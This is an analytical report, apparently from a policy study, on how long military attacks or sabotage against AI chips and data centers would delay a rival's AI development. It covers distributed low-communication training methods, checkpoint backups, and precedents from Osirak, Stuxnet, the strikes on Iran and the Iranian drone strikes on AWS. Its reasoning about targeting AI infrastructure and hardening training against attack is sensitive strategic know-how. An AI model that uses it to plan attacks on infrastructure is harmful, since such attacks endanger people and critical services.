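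In the study, attacks on chip production stop being much use around the time the capabilities of powerful models start to become clear. A government that waited for this evidence that a project is dangerous would need to attack the data centers directly, which would buy a shorter delay. If it acted earlier, it would be starting a war based only on a forecast of the danger.

Forecasts based on compute have not been stable enough to rely on for timing an attack. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, using the same general approach in about 2000, both chose the late 2020s. Cotra's median was 2050, while *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. A government that wanted to attack three years before superintelligence would get very different dates from these forecasts and could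 easily attack decades early or too late.

The window for a late attack might also be very short. Forethought calculates that if a country had 100 times as much compute as it would in 2030, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. The attacker might not reach a decision in that time, let alone benefit from the delay.

### Would software make up the difference?

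Rapid software progress is the main reason the study finds such short delays for late attacks. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, a country with a tenth of its former chips has as much effective compute as before. Forethought estimates that after AI has automated AI research, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reached its limits. At the recent pace of a tenfold gain per year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. If these estimates are right, software alone could eventually make up for almost any loss of chips.

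How quickly it would do so is less clear. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and an attack would leave them with less. Forethought itself acknowledges that a shortage of compute might prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion. In that case the victim would have to wait for new chips, and destroying the old ones would cause a longer delay than the study finds.

The study also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. But Scher noted that some of the most important innovations deliver their full benefit only in large training runs. A country with few surviving chips could keep developing good ideas but get little use from them until it had rebuilt. This again suggests a longer delay, followed by unusually fast progress once the chips arrived, because researchers would have a stock of untried methods.

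A country that lost its data centers could also keep learning from foreign research, including whatever the attacker's own labs published, which would shorten the delay. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most algorithmic advances spread quickly between countries.

The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted for MIRI limits dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. A long delay would require slowing both, and an attack on chips would not directly slow research.

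### Would anyone pay to rebuild?

The study assumes that the victim intends to keep racing and will spend whatever it takes to keep to its original construction schedule. Private investors might not spend that much. As the modeler acknowledges, they and their insurers would be reluctant to pay for billion-dollar buildings after a foreign power had shown it was willing to destroy them. If private funding stopped, new capacity would no longer make up for the losses, and the delay could be much longer than five years. The government could pay instead, but it would be doing so during a military crisis, with many other demands on its budget.

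Commercial incentives normally favor building fast. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, models the finances of data centers and finds that the time it takes to power one up matters more than energy costs or tax incentives. It estimates that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life.

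The delay would depend heavily on whether the country treated rebuilding as a national emergency, which an attacker would have to guess in advance. Emergency rebuilding could be faster than peacetime projects, which can wait a long time for permits and grid connections. A frightened government could shorten those queues or put AI projects at the front of them, but it could do little about the time needed to manufacture equipment and put up buildings.

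An attack could also have the opposite political effect from the one the study assumes. The victim might decide that the race was too dangerous and agree to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues are counting on the threat of attack to have this effect. A model of chips and algorithms cannot predict how long a delay caused by such a political decision would last.

### How much compute does China have?

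The study starts from an estimate that China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. It lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that American controls will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. Other writers use similar figures. Astral Codex Ten gives the United States ten times as much compute as China, and the AI Futures Project's treaty scenario starts with 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China.

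These figures may still be too low, because estimates of Chinese capacity differ widely. If China has more compute than the study assumes, or keeps its access to foreign chips, an American attack would have to cover more sites, China would recover faster, and the delay would be shorter.

If China attacked American compute, China's own share would mostly affect how much it gained from the delay. With a tenth as much compute as the United States, China might spend the whole delay catching up and still not overtake it. With a larger share, China would gain more from the same delay. The low estimate therefore makes a Chinese attack look less worthwhile and an American attack look more effective.

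### Other estimates of the delay

Few people have published a figure for how long an attack would delay AI, but there are estimates of how much of a lead extra compute gives. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, or between half a generation and a full generation of models. This is close to the one year that the simple formula gives for a tenfold loss. The estimate supports the idea that even very large losses of compute would delay the victim by a few years at most, as long as it can keep expanding its compute afterwards.

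The actual gap between American and Chinese models has been smaller than this. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that it shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening chip export controls, so restricting China's compute did not keep it a year behind. But China was following a leader whose products it could study, which is easier than going first. A leading country hit by an attack would have nobody ahead to learn from until its rival overtook it, so the Chinese experience is probably a better guide to attacks on a country that is behind.

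Delaney allows that an attack could set AI development back by years if it damaged electronics and power grids across much of the United States, but such an attack would be a catastrophe for the whole country. Delaney adds that an attack could cause delay even if the defenses held, because the leader would have to put time, effort and money into protecting AI projects instead of getting further ahead. Delaney advised the modeler, so the two sources should not count as fully independent. The study and Forethought's figures are not fully independent either, since both draw on the AI Futures Project.

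The longest delay in this literature is the ten years in *AI 2040*, which come from an agreement between the United States and China to hold back dangerous software, not from an attack. The scenario describes a hoped-for outcome and is no evidence that governments would agree to it. But the delay is twice the upper end of the study's range, and it applies to both countries, whereas an attacker that continues its own project only changes who is likely to finish first.

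The modeler also doubts that a delay gained by force would be worth as much as an equal delay gained by agreement. If the victim still won the race, it would have less reason to treat its attacker generously. It might also move its most important AI work into protected facilities under military control and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. If the attacker had acted out of fear of an uncontrolled superintelligence, its rival could spend the delay working faster, and in secret, on the most dangerous systems.

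## Does spreading training over many sites protect it as mobility protects missiles?

A mobile missile can survive an attack because the attacker does not know where it is. A data center does not move, but a developer can divide a training run among several of them, so that losing one leaves the others working. Distance makes this difficult because the chips in a training run exchange so much data, and developers have preferred to keep them close together. However, new training methods need far less exchange, and the largest AI companies are building networks to join distant sites.

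### Why training favors concentration

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, processes a different part of the data, and calculates how the model's parameters, or weights, should change to fit that part. The groups then combine their results and update every copy in the same way before the next step. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a delay anywhere holds up the whole job, because the other chips sit idle until the results arrive. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 of these steps.

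Because of this constant exchange, developers normally train a large model in one data center, as Reddy (2026) notes in *A Link Budget for Learning*. Distance matters even inside the building. Microsoft built its newest AI data centers on two floors partly to shorten the cables between racks of chips, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

Over longer distances, the amount of data is usually the bigger obstacle. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each site sends one two-byte number for every parameter after each training step. Each exchange is then 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), which takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second. If the chips need five seconds to compute a step (an invented figure), they will be idle 97 percent of the time, and a run that takes 100 days at one site will take about nine years.

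If the sites exchange results only once every 500 steps, the 160 seconds work out to 0.32 seconds per step, and the same run takes about 106 days. This estimate leaves out overheads such as the time to combine the results and resend lost data. It also assumes the model learns just as well with fewer exchanges, which is not quite true.

### Exchanging updates less often

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method for doing this, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. All the sites start a round with the same weights. Each then trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps and ends up with slightly different weights. The sites exchange only the total change:

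Δ = average over all sites of (weights at the start − weights at the end)

A second optimizer, a rule for turning a suggested change into new weights, then uses Δ to update the shared model. It has momentum, so it carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. The developers found that using it produced a much better model than averaging the sites' weights. According to Epoch AI, they could let each site train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance.

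DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but each site still has to send its whole update at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends their updates at different times while training continues. It also rounds each number sent to four bits. In the trillion-parameter example, rounding would shrink an exchange from 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, which would take 40 seconds to send over the same link, mostly while the sites continued computing.

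With either method, every site still waits for the slowest one. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed this wait. Each site keeps training while a coordinating program combines whatever updates have arrived, even if they come from only one site. A site that has been offline for a long time can copy the current state from another site and rejoin.

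These methods reduce model quality somewhat because the copies of the model trained at separate sites diverge, and averaging their changes does not fully correct this. Epoch AI, citing work by Charles and colleagues, reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, a run over 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model, and a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

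Google's newer results are better. In tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, training across eight separate groups of chips produced models about as good as conventional training did. In one comparison, their average score on text and image benchmarks was 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for conventional training. But frontier models can have more than a hundred times as many parameters, and nobody has published such a comparison at that size. The loss of quality is probably modest for a few large sites and could be serious for thousands of small ones.

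Douillard and colleagues also simulated frequent hardware failures. They assumed a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight decoupled groups, the simulated cluster did 88 percent of the useful work it could have done without failures. Conventional training did 58 percent when it could drop the affected chips and continue. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* by Douillard (2026), shows 27 percent for conventional training that has to stop for every fault.

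Google also removed entire groups of chips during tests, and training continued. This is encouraging for a developer that fears an attack, but the failed hardware in these tests came back online. A run that permanently lost most of its sites would continue much more slowly.

### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that split a training run across their own clusters from communities that train a model over the internet. The internet runs are more dispersed, but they are far smaller than frontier runs.

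The best-documented distributed training run produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of about 17 and at most 20 in any round. Each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

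To make the exchange this short, the software divided the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, rounded to two bits. It saved the rest to add to later updates. This cut the data sent by a factor of more than 146. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in 2024, used less compression, and its chips were computing only about 82 percent of the time.

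Orion-100B has more parameters. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that it trained at about 65 percent of the speed of equivalent data center training and calls the infrastructure globally distributed. However, TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the run used 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five data centers, all in the United States. By a rough calculation, these chips would need about eight years to train a model of this size on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), the amount Meta used for its LLaMA-2-70B in 2023. Cruz describes Orion as an early pre-training run, so its parameter count is a poor guide to how much training it has had.

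The vendor 0G has a competing claim to the largest model, the 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX of 2025, but describes DiLoCoX as a general training framework rather than a single run.

| Run | Parameters | Where it trained | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, over the internet | Computing 94.5 percent of the time |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 chips in five US data centers, over the internet | About 65 percent of data center speed |
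| Pluralis open run | 7.5 billion | More than 1,700 consumer chips, over the internet | No comparable figure |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times as fast as conventional exchange |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Undisclosed | Several Google data centers | Useful training 93 percent of the time |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant's 94.5 percent, for example, reflects only time lost to communication, while Gemini's 93 percent also reflects time lost to failures.

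Total training compute is a better way to compare these runs with the frontier. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 5 × 10^23 operations for Covenant's 1.1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, is about a thousand times higher. Covenant scores about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

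The compute gap between decentralized and frontier training could narrow. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at that scale but doubts that their users will find enough chips this decade. In late 2025, the largest active network it found, then training Covenant, would have needed about 18 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks such networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, judging by past volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network.

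### How companies join their sites

Large companies can afford fast private links, which allow sites to exchange results after every training step. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google did this for the largest of its first Gemini models, which it trained across multiple data centers. For the later model described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google connected several groups of 8,960 chips each. Hardware failed several times an hour, but the system could drop the affected chips and resume within tens of seconds, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements as it had before. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 93 percent efficiency for this run and 97 percent for the earlier, smaller one.

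These runs are weak evidence about training over long distances, since Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the Gemini 2.5 data centers as nearby buildings. It also mentions a 2025 test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters to train GPT-4.5, according to the online notes *Multicluster training*.

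Companies have since announced much bigger networks. Microsoft says its new AI data centers in different states can run a single training job over dedicated fiber, but its announcements give no measured efficiency for such a job. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) says Google can connect more than a million of its chips at several sites into one training cluster, but does not report a run that used this capability.

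Companies spread training over many sites mainly to get enough electricity, and any protection against attack is a side effect. Koley and Singh (2026) point out in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* that moving power is much harder than moving data, so Google puts data centers where it can get power and connects them by fiber.

Epoch AI modeled a 10-gigawatt training run, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, divided among 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about 4.8 seconds to compute. To keep the slowdown under 5 percent, each exchange of data between sites would have to finish within a quarter of a second. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the data in the remaining time would require a connection of 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity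 of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

Such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that training over it is technically feasible and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The calculation rests on favorable assumptions, including that engineers have already solved the problems of coordinating the chips within each site.

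Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power. Long links can fail, splitting work across sites complicates the engineering, and fiber that crosses state lines needs many permits. A single campus can also run future training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to divide clusters of more than 10 gigawatts into sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Each site would still be one of the largest electricity users in its area.

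### Work that spreads more easily

Inference needs no exchange between sites, because each site can run its own copy of the finished model and answer its own users' questions. Companies also have a reason to spread inference out. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that users get faster answers from a data center near them.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is also easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Much of the work is generating attempts, which is a form of inference. The chips doing this can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for every change to the weights. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, so a site could send 50 million of them in the 2 terabytes that one full exchange takes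 in the trillion-parameter example. The site would also have to download new weights from time to time.

Prime Intellect, which specializes in decentralized training, demonstrated the approach with INTELLECT-2. More than 800 computers generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated its weights. The company trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally, so the method does not remove the advantages of a single cluster.

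Most of a frontier developer's compute goes to work other than final training runs, and much of that work can move to other sites even if no fast link connects them. An attack on one large site would therefore disrupt some kinds of work more than others.

### Dispersed, mobile or hidden

A force is dispersed if it occupies many places, mobile if it can move faster than an attacker can respond, and hidden if the attacker does not know where it is. Missile submarines are all three. Truck-mounted missiles can be too, although satellites and drones are making them easier to track.

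Training spread over several large data centers is dispersed but not mobile, so its closest nuclear counterpart is a field of missile silos. An attacker that knows where all the silos are mainly needs enough weapons to destroy them. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman silos, built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, while Epoch AI's very large hypothetical training run uses 23 ordinary sites. Dispersal on this scale makes an attack larger, more expensive and harder to pass off as a limited raid, but the attacker still doesn't have to search for the sites.

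Brookings notes that some chips are portable enough to smuggle, but they can't train a model on a truck because training requires a building with electricity, cooling and fast connections between thousands of chips. A missile on a truck carries almost everything it needs for launch and may have to survive for only a few hours, whereas a training run has to continue for months.

The owner can move training between sites. This helps if the attacker can destroy only a few sites and doesn't know where the model is being trained, but an attacker able to destroy every large site wouldn't need to know.

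Large sites are not hidden either. Brookings calls data centers costly to conceal, and outsiders can find many of them with satellite images and public records. A run over thousands of small computers would be harder to locate, but such runs are still far too small to produce a frontier model. This could change if training came to need less compute. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help states monitor one another in that case, but AI Frontiers objects that the tools do not exist yet.

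After an attack, a government might try to pool its surviving chips into a dispersed network. Training methods that need little communication between sites make this more realistic. Google's test with a 12-billion-parameter model used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get from existing internet connections. In another test, combining two generations of chips did not reduce the model's quality, even though the slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest.

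Google has also tested adding chips during a training run. Douillard and colleagues quadrupled the compute for half of the training work on a 2-billion-parameter model. The decoupled run finished in 62 percent of the original time, nearly the best result possible, while conventional training took 80 percent. If this works for much larger models, a government could add surviving sites one at a time instead of gathering all the chips in one place. It would still have to adapt the software, and the power and network connections would have to have survived.

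### What a copy of the model preserves

A copy of the weights, checkpoints and code is much more like a hidden missile than a data center is. It fits on ordinary storage, uses almost no power and can be kept anywhere. An attacker that destroyed every known cluster could not be sure it had destroyed every copy.

A developer could easily copy a model's checkpoint and training data to other sites before an attack, and replace the checkpoint every few hours. Koley and Singh calculate that a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) takes 22.2 hours to send at 100 gigabits per second, or 0.7 hours at 3.2 terabits per second. A full checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model might take 16 terabytes, because it includes the optimizer's records as well as the weights. The slower link could send this in about 21 minutes. The 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take roughly another 80 minutes at four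 bytes per token, though images and video would take far longer.

Data-parallel training at several sites creates such copies automatically, since each site has a complete model. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps and each step takes five seconds, destroying one site loses at most about 42 minutes of that site's contribution. Some distributed methods don't create full copies. The Orion and Pluralis runs, for example, divided the model itself, so that different chips held different layers. A developer using this approach needs separate backups, or the loss of one site could leave the model without some of its layers.

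With a checkpoint, a developer who loses a cluster 90 days into a 100-day run has only ten days of work left, however long those take on the surviving chips. If a share s of the run's computing capacity survives and R days of training were left, the delay is:

delay = R × (1/s − 1)

Suppose an attack destroys eight of ten equal sites, so that s is 0.2. If the training run had 50 days left, the other two sites would need 250 days to finish it, a delay of 200 days. If it had only ten days left, the delay would be 40 days. Using chips from other projects or accepting a less thoroughly trained model would shorten the delay. Developers can also adjust a run that has less compute than planned. When Covenant-72B had fewer participants than expected, Lidin and colleagues extended its training schedule.

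This weakens an attacker's case for waiting until a run is nearly complete. By then, little training is left to prevent, and a backup contains almost all of the progress.

But a copy can't do anything without chips. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days and an attack destroys them all halfway through. The remaining work is 5 million chip-days, which would take 500 days on 10,000 replacement chips of the same kind. A single rack of the kind Microsoft installs, with 72 chips and more than 14 terabytes of memory, could hold a trillion-parameter model and use it to answer questions, but it would need about 190 years to finish the training.

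A finished model is harder to eliminate, because it can run on far fewer chips than training requires. Its owner would still need many chips to run enough copies for a large research program or military campaign. If the model's advantage comes from doing the work of many thousands of experts at once, a few surviving racks may not make it decisive.

Copies therefore deter an attack less well than missile submarines do, because they only shorten the victim's recovery. That recovery may take months or years, and the attacker can use that time.

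Each copy also gives spies another chance to steal the model. A rival with a stolen checkpoint, the accompanying code and enough chips could finish the training itself. For a government afraid of falling behind, that could be more useful than destroying the cluster.

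## What have attacks on nuclear programs and data centers achieved?

No state is publicly known to have attacked a frontier training run, so the evidence must come from similar cases. Governments have bombed or sabotaged nuclear programs several times since the Second World War, usually to stop a rival from getting its first nuclear weapon. In March 2026, Iran also damaged commercial data centers. These physically resemble a training cluster more than nuclear facilities do, but Iran attacked them for different reasons.

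### Enrichment plants and training clusters

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that bombs and most reactors need. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually with fast-spinning centrifuges that separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Whether the plant produces reactor fuel or bomb material depends on how far its owner enriches the uranium. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives 4.5 percent as the level for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and 90 percent as weapons-grade.

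A training cluster is more like this plant than like a missile silo, because both the plant and the cluster make something that might later become a weapon, while a silo holds a finished one. The time an attacker gains by destroying a plant or a cluster depends partly on what the owner has already produced.

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235. To reach 4.5 percent uranium-235, it has to remove about 844 of the other atoms. To reach 60 percent it has to remove 988, and to reach 90 percent, 992. This arithmetic is simplified, but it shows why a stockpile at 60 percent is like a checkpoint from late in a training run. In both cases, most of the work is done, and the product survives the loss of the machines if the owner has moved it somewhere safe.

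The comparison between nuclear programs and AI data centers has limits. A developer can copy a model checkpoint to another country in minutes, whereas each kilogram of uranium is in one place, where an inspector can weigh it. Physicists know roughly how much highly enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much training would produce a decisive model. An enrichment plant is easier to hide than a large cluster because it can fit in a tunnel and needs far less electricity. AI compute grows much faster than any enrichment program has, so a one-time loss should matter less.

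Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories in which a country's AI capability depends on its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and a rival can try to reduce any of them. The researchers have not yet turned the model into a numerical simulation, so it can't predict how long a given loss would delay a country.

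### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not started operating. Reactors produce plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it for weapons. Israel had first tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a 2004 thesis.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but scholars still dispute how it affected Iraq's chances of getting a bomb. The academic blog Duck of Minerva quotes an optimistic claim that the attack halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions forever, and contrasts it with the work of the political scientist Dan Reiter. He argued that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a weapon, and that illegal production would probably have led suppliers to cut off its fuel. He also thought the attack might have made Saddam more determined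 to get a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the article drew on material that was unavailable before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Revisiting Osirak* describes Iraq's nuclear effort before the raid as drifting, with inconsistent political support for a weapon. The raid forced Iraq to use a harder and slower technical route, and the new program was grossly inefficient. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

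An attack can therefore leave a program with more work to do and still cause it to finish sooner. In a hypothetical example, a program has 20 units of work left and completes one a year, so it needs 20 years. An attack doubles the remaining work to 40 units, but the frightened government raises its pace to five units a year and finishes in eight years. The attacker gains time only if the remaining work grows by a larger factor than the amount completed each year.

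Israel's 1981 raid did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Iraq's program continued until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid, but Saddam was at war with Iran and might well have ordered a weapons program during the 1980s anyway. If so, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by removing one route to it.

In an AI race, the equivalent of Iraq's backlash would be a government taking over its commercial labs and pooling their chips. In some of the modeled attacks on compute, this nearly cancels the delay. A country already racing as fast as it could would have less room to increase its effort than Iraq had.

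### The wider record

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials. Some of these attacks took place during wars already under way, so the attacker had less reason to fear provoking one.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tried to explain when states attack nuclear programs. They collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. Many scholars had argued that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back, but they found evidence against this. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. If the threat seemed serious enough, they accepted substantial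 consequences.

This makes an attack on AI compute somewhat easier to imagine, since a government that expected a rival to dominate it might also accept serious consequences. But the study concerns countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both have them. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided not to.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from *International Security*, the journal that published Braut-Hegghammer's article, concludes that air strikes do not always produce the desired results. They may stop a program temporarily, but a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts. It may also move the program underground, which can give the attacker a false sense of security.

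Israel's 2007 raid on a reactor in Syria is a better example of success. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, but it had relied on North Korea to build it, and a civil war began in Syria in 2011. It is much harder to stop a program in a country whose own engineers and factories can replace what is destroyed. The United States and China could each replace much of their AI infrastructure this way, though both depend on other countries for some of their chips.

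### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment plant in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially accepted responsibility. Stuxnet is the closest nuclear precedent for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect against AI projects.

The direct damage from Stuxnet seems to have been modest. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in December 2010 that it might have broken about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed at Natanz. Losing a tenth of its production for a year would have set Iran back about five weeks.

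The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates of the delay were far longer, at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were skeptical. If the official estimates are right, most of the delay must have been indirect. For example, Iranian engineers may have spent months looking for the fault or put off installing new machines.

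Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence for a serious delay was inconclusive, noting that Iran's enrichment capacity grew while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying it. This doesn't settle the dispute, because capacity might have grown even faster without the attack. The official estimate also depends on a guess about what Iran would otherwise have achieved.

Sabotage of an AI project could cause a similar indirect delay if developers stopped trusting their equipment and spent weeks checking it. That delay would be just as hard to measure from outside. Whatever delay Stuxnet caused, Israel and the United States still decided to bomb the Iranian program 15 years later.

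### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign. Their main stated aim was to keep Iran from building nuclear weapons, although Iran has long insisted its program is peaceful. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, except for one at Isfahan that international inspectors have never seen.

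Officials soon disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. In a leaked preliminary report, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates were partly about different things. Restarting a few centrifuges takes less time than rebuilding an industry, and Iran might be able to make a bomb without rebuilding the industry if it still has its stockpile of enriched uranium.

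By November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, the IAEA still could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The article dates the agency's last figure, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, to June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi has warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

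The IAEA also does not know the exact location or condition of the uninspected plant, or whether it contains nuclear material. According to Reuters, Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started before they could. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

The campaign clearly damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it also left outsiders knowing much less about the program. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month. The Associated Press reports that they have had no access to the bombed sites since the attacks and have inspected only one Iranian facility, Bushehr. Iran refuses to discuss further inspections while President Trump threatens new strikes. It has also complained about an American offer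 of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. At a meeting of the agency's board on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Destroying most of Iran's enrichment capacity did not end the confrontation. On February 28, 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended, the United States and Israel began a new war in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck command centers, air defenses and missile sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports hits on nuclear facilities as well. The new war had much broader targets, so it does not prove that Iran had repaired its plants.

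A government that bombed a rival's AI clusters could face similar problems. It could count the ruined buildings in satellite images, but it might not know whether training had resumed elsewhere. The rival would probably expel any inspectors it had been admitting.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the new war began, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Balents (2026) writes in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that these were the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centers.

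AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The National (2026) reported that the damage disrupted services that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on.

Amazon Web Services' (AWS) first estimates of the recovery time were far too short. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the early notices about Bahrain with their timestamps. *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company that uses AWS, dates a later estimate to April 30. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) covers the September announcement that some data was permanently lost.

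| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers about Bahrain |
|---|---|
| March 2, 09:03 UTC | Recovery should take many hours |
| March 2, 14:23 UTC | At least a day |
| March 3, 00:22 UTC | A prolonged recovery |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in Bahrain is unrecoverable; next update in early 2027 |

Part of the reason is that the damage got worse. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers separate enough that one zone can keep working if another fails. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, and the whole region went offline. In the UAE, the permanent data loss affected one of the three zones. As of September, AWS was still trying to recover the other two, including one that had been working normally just after the strikes.

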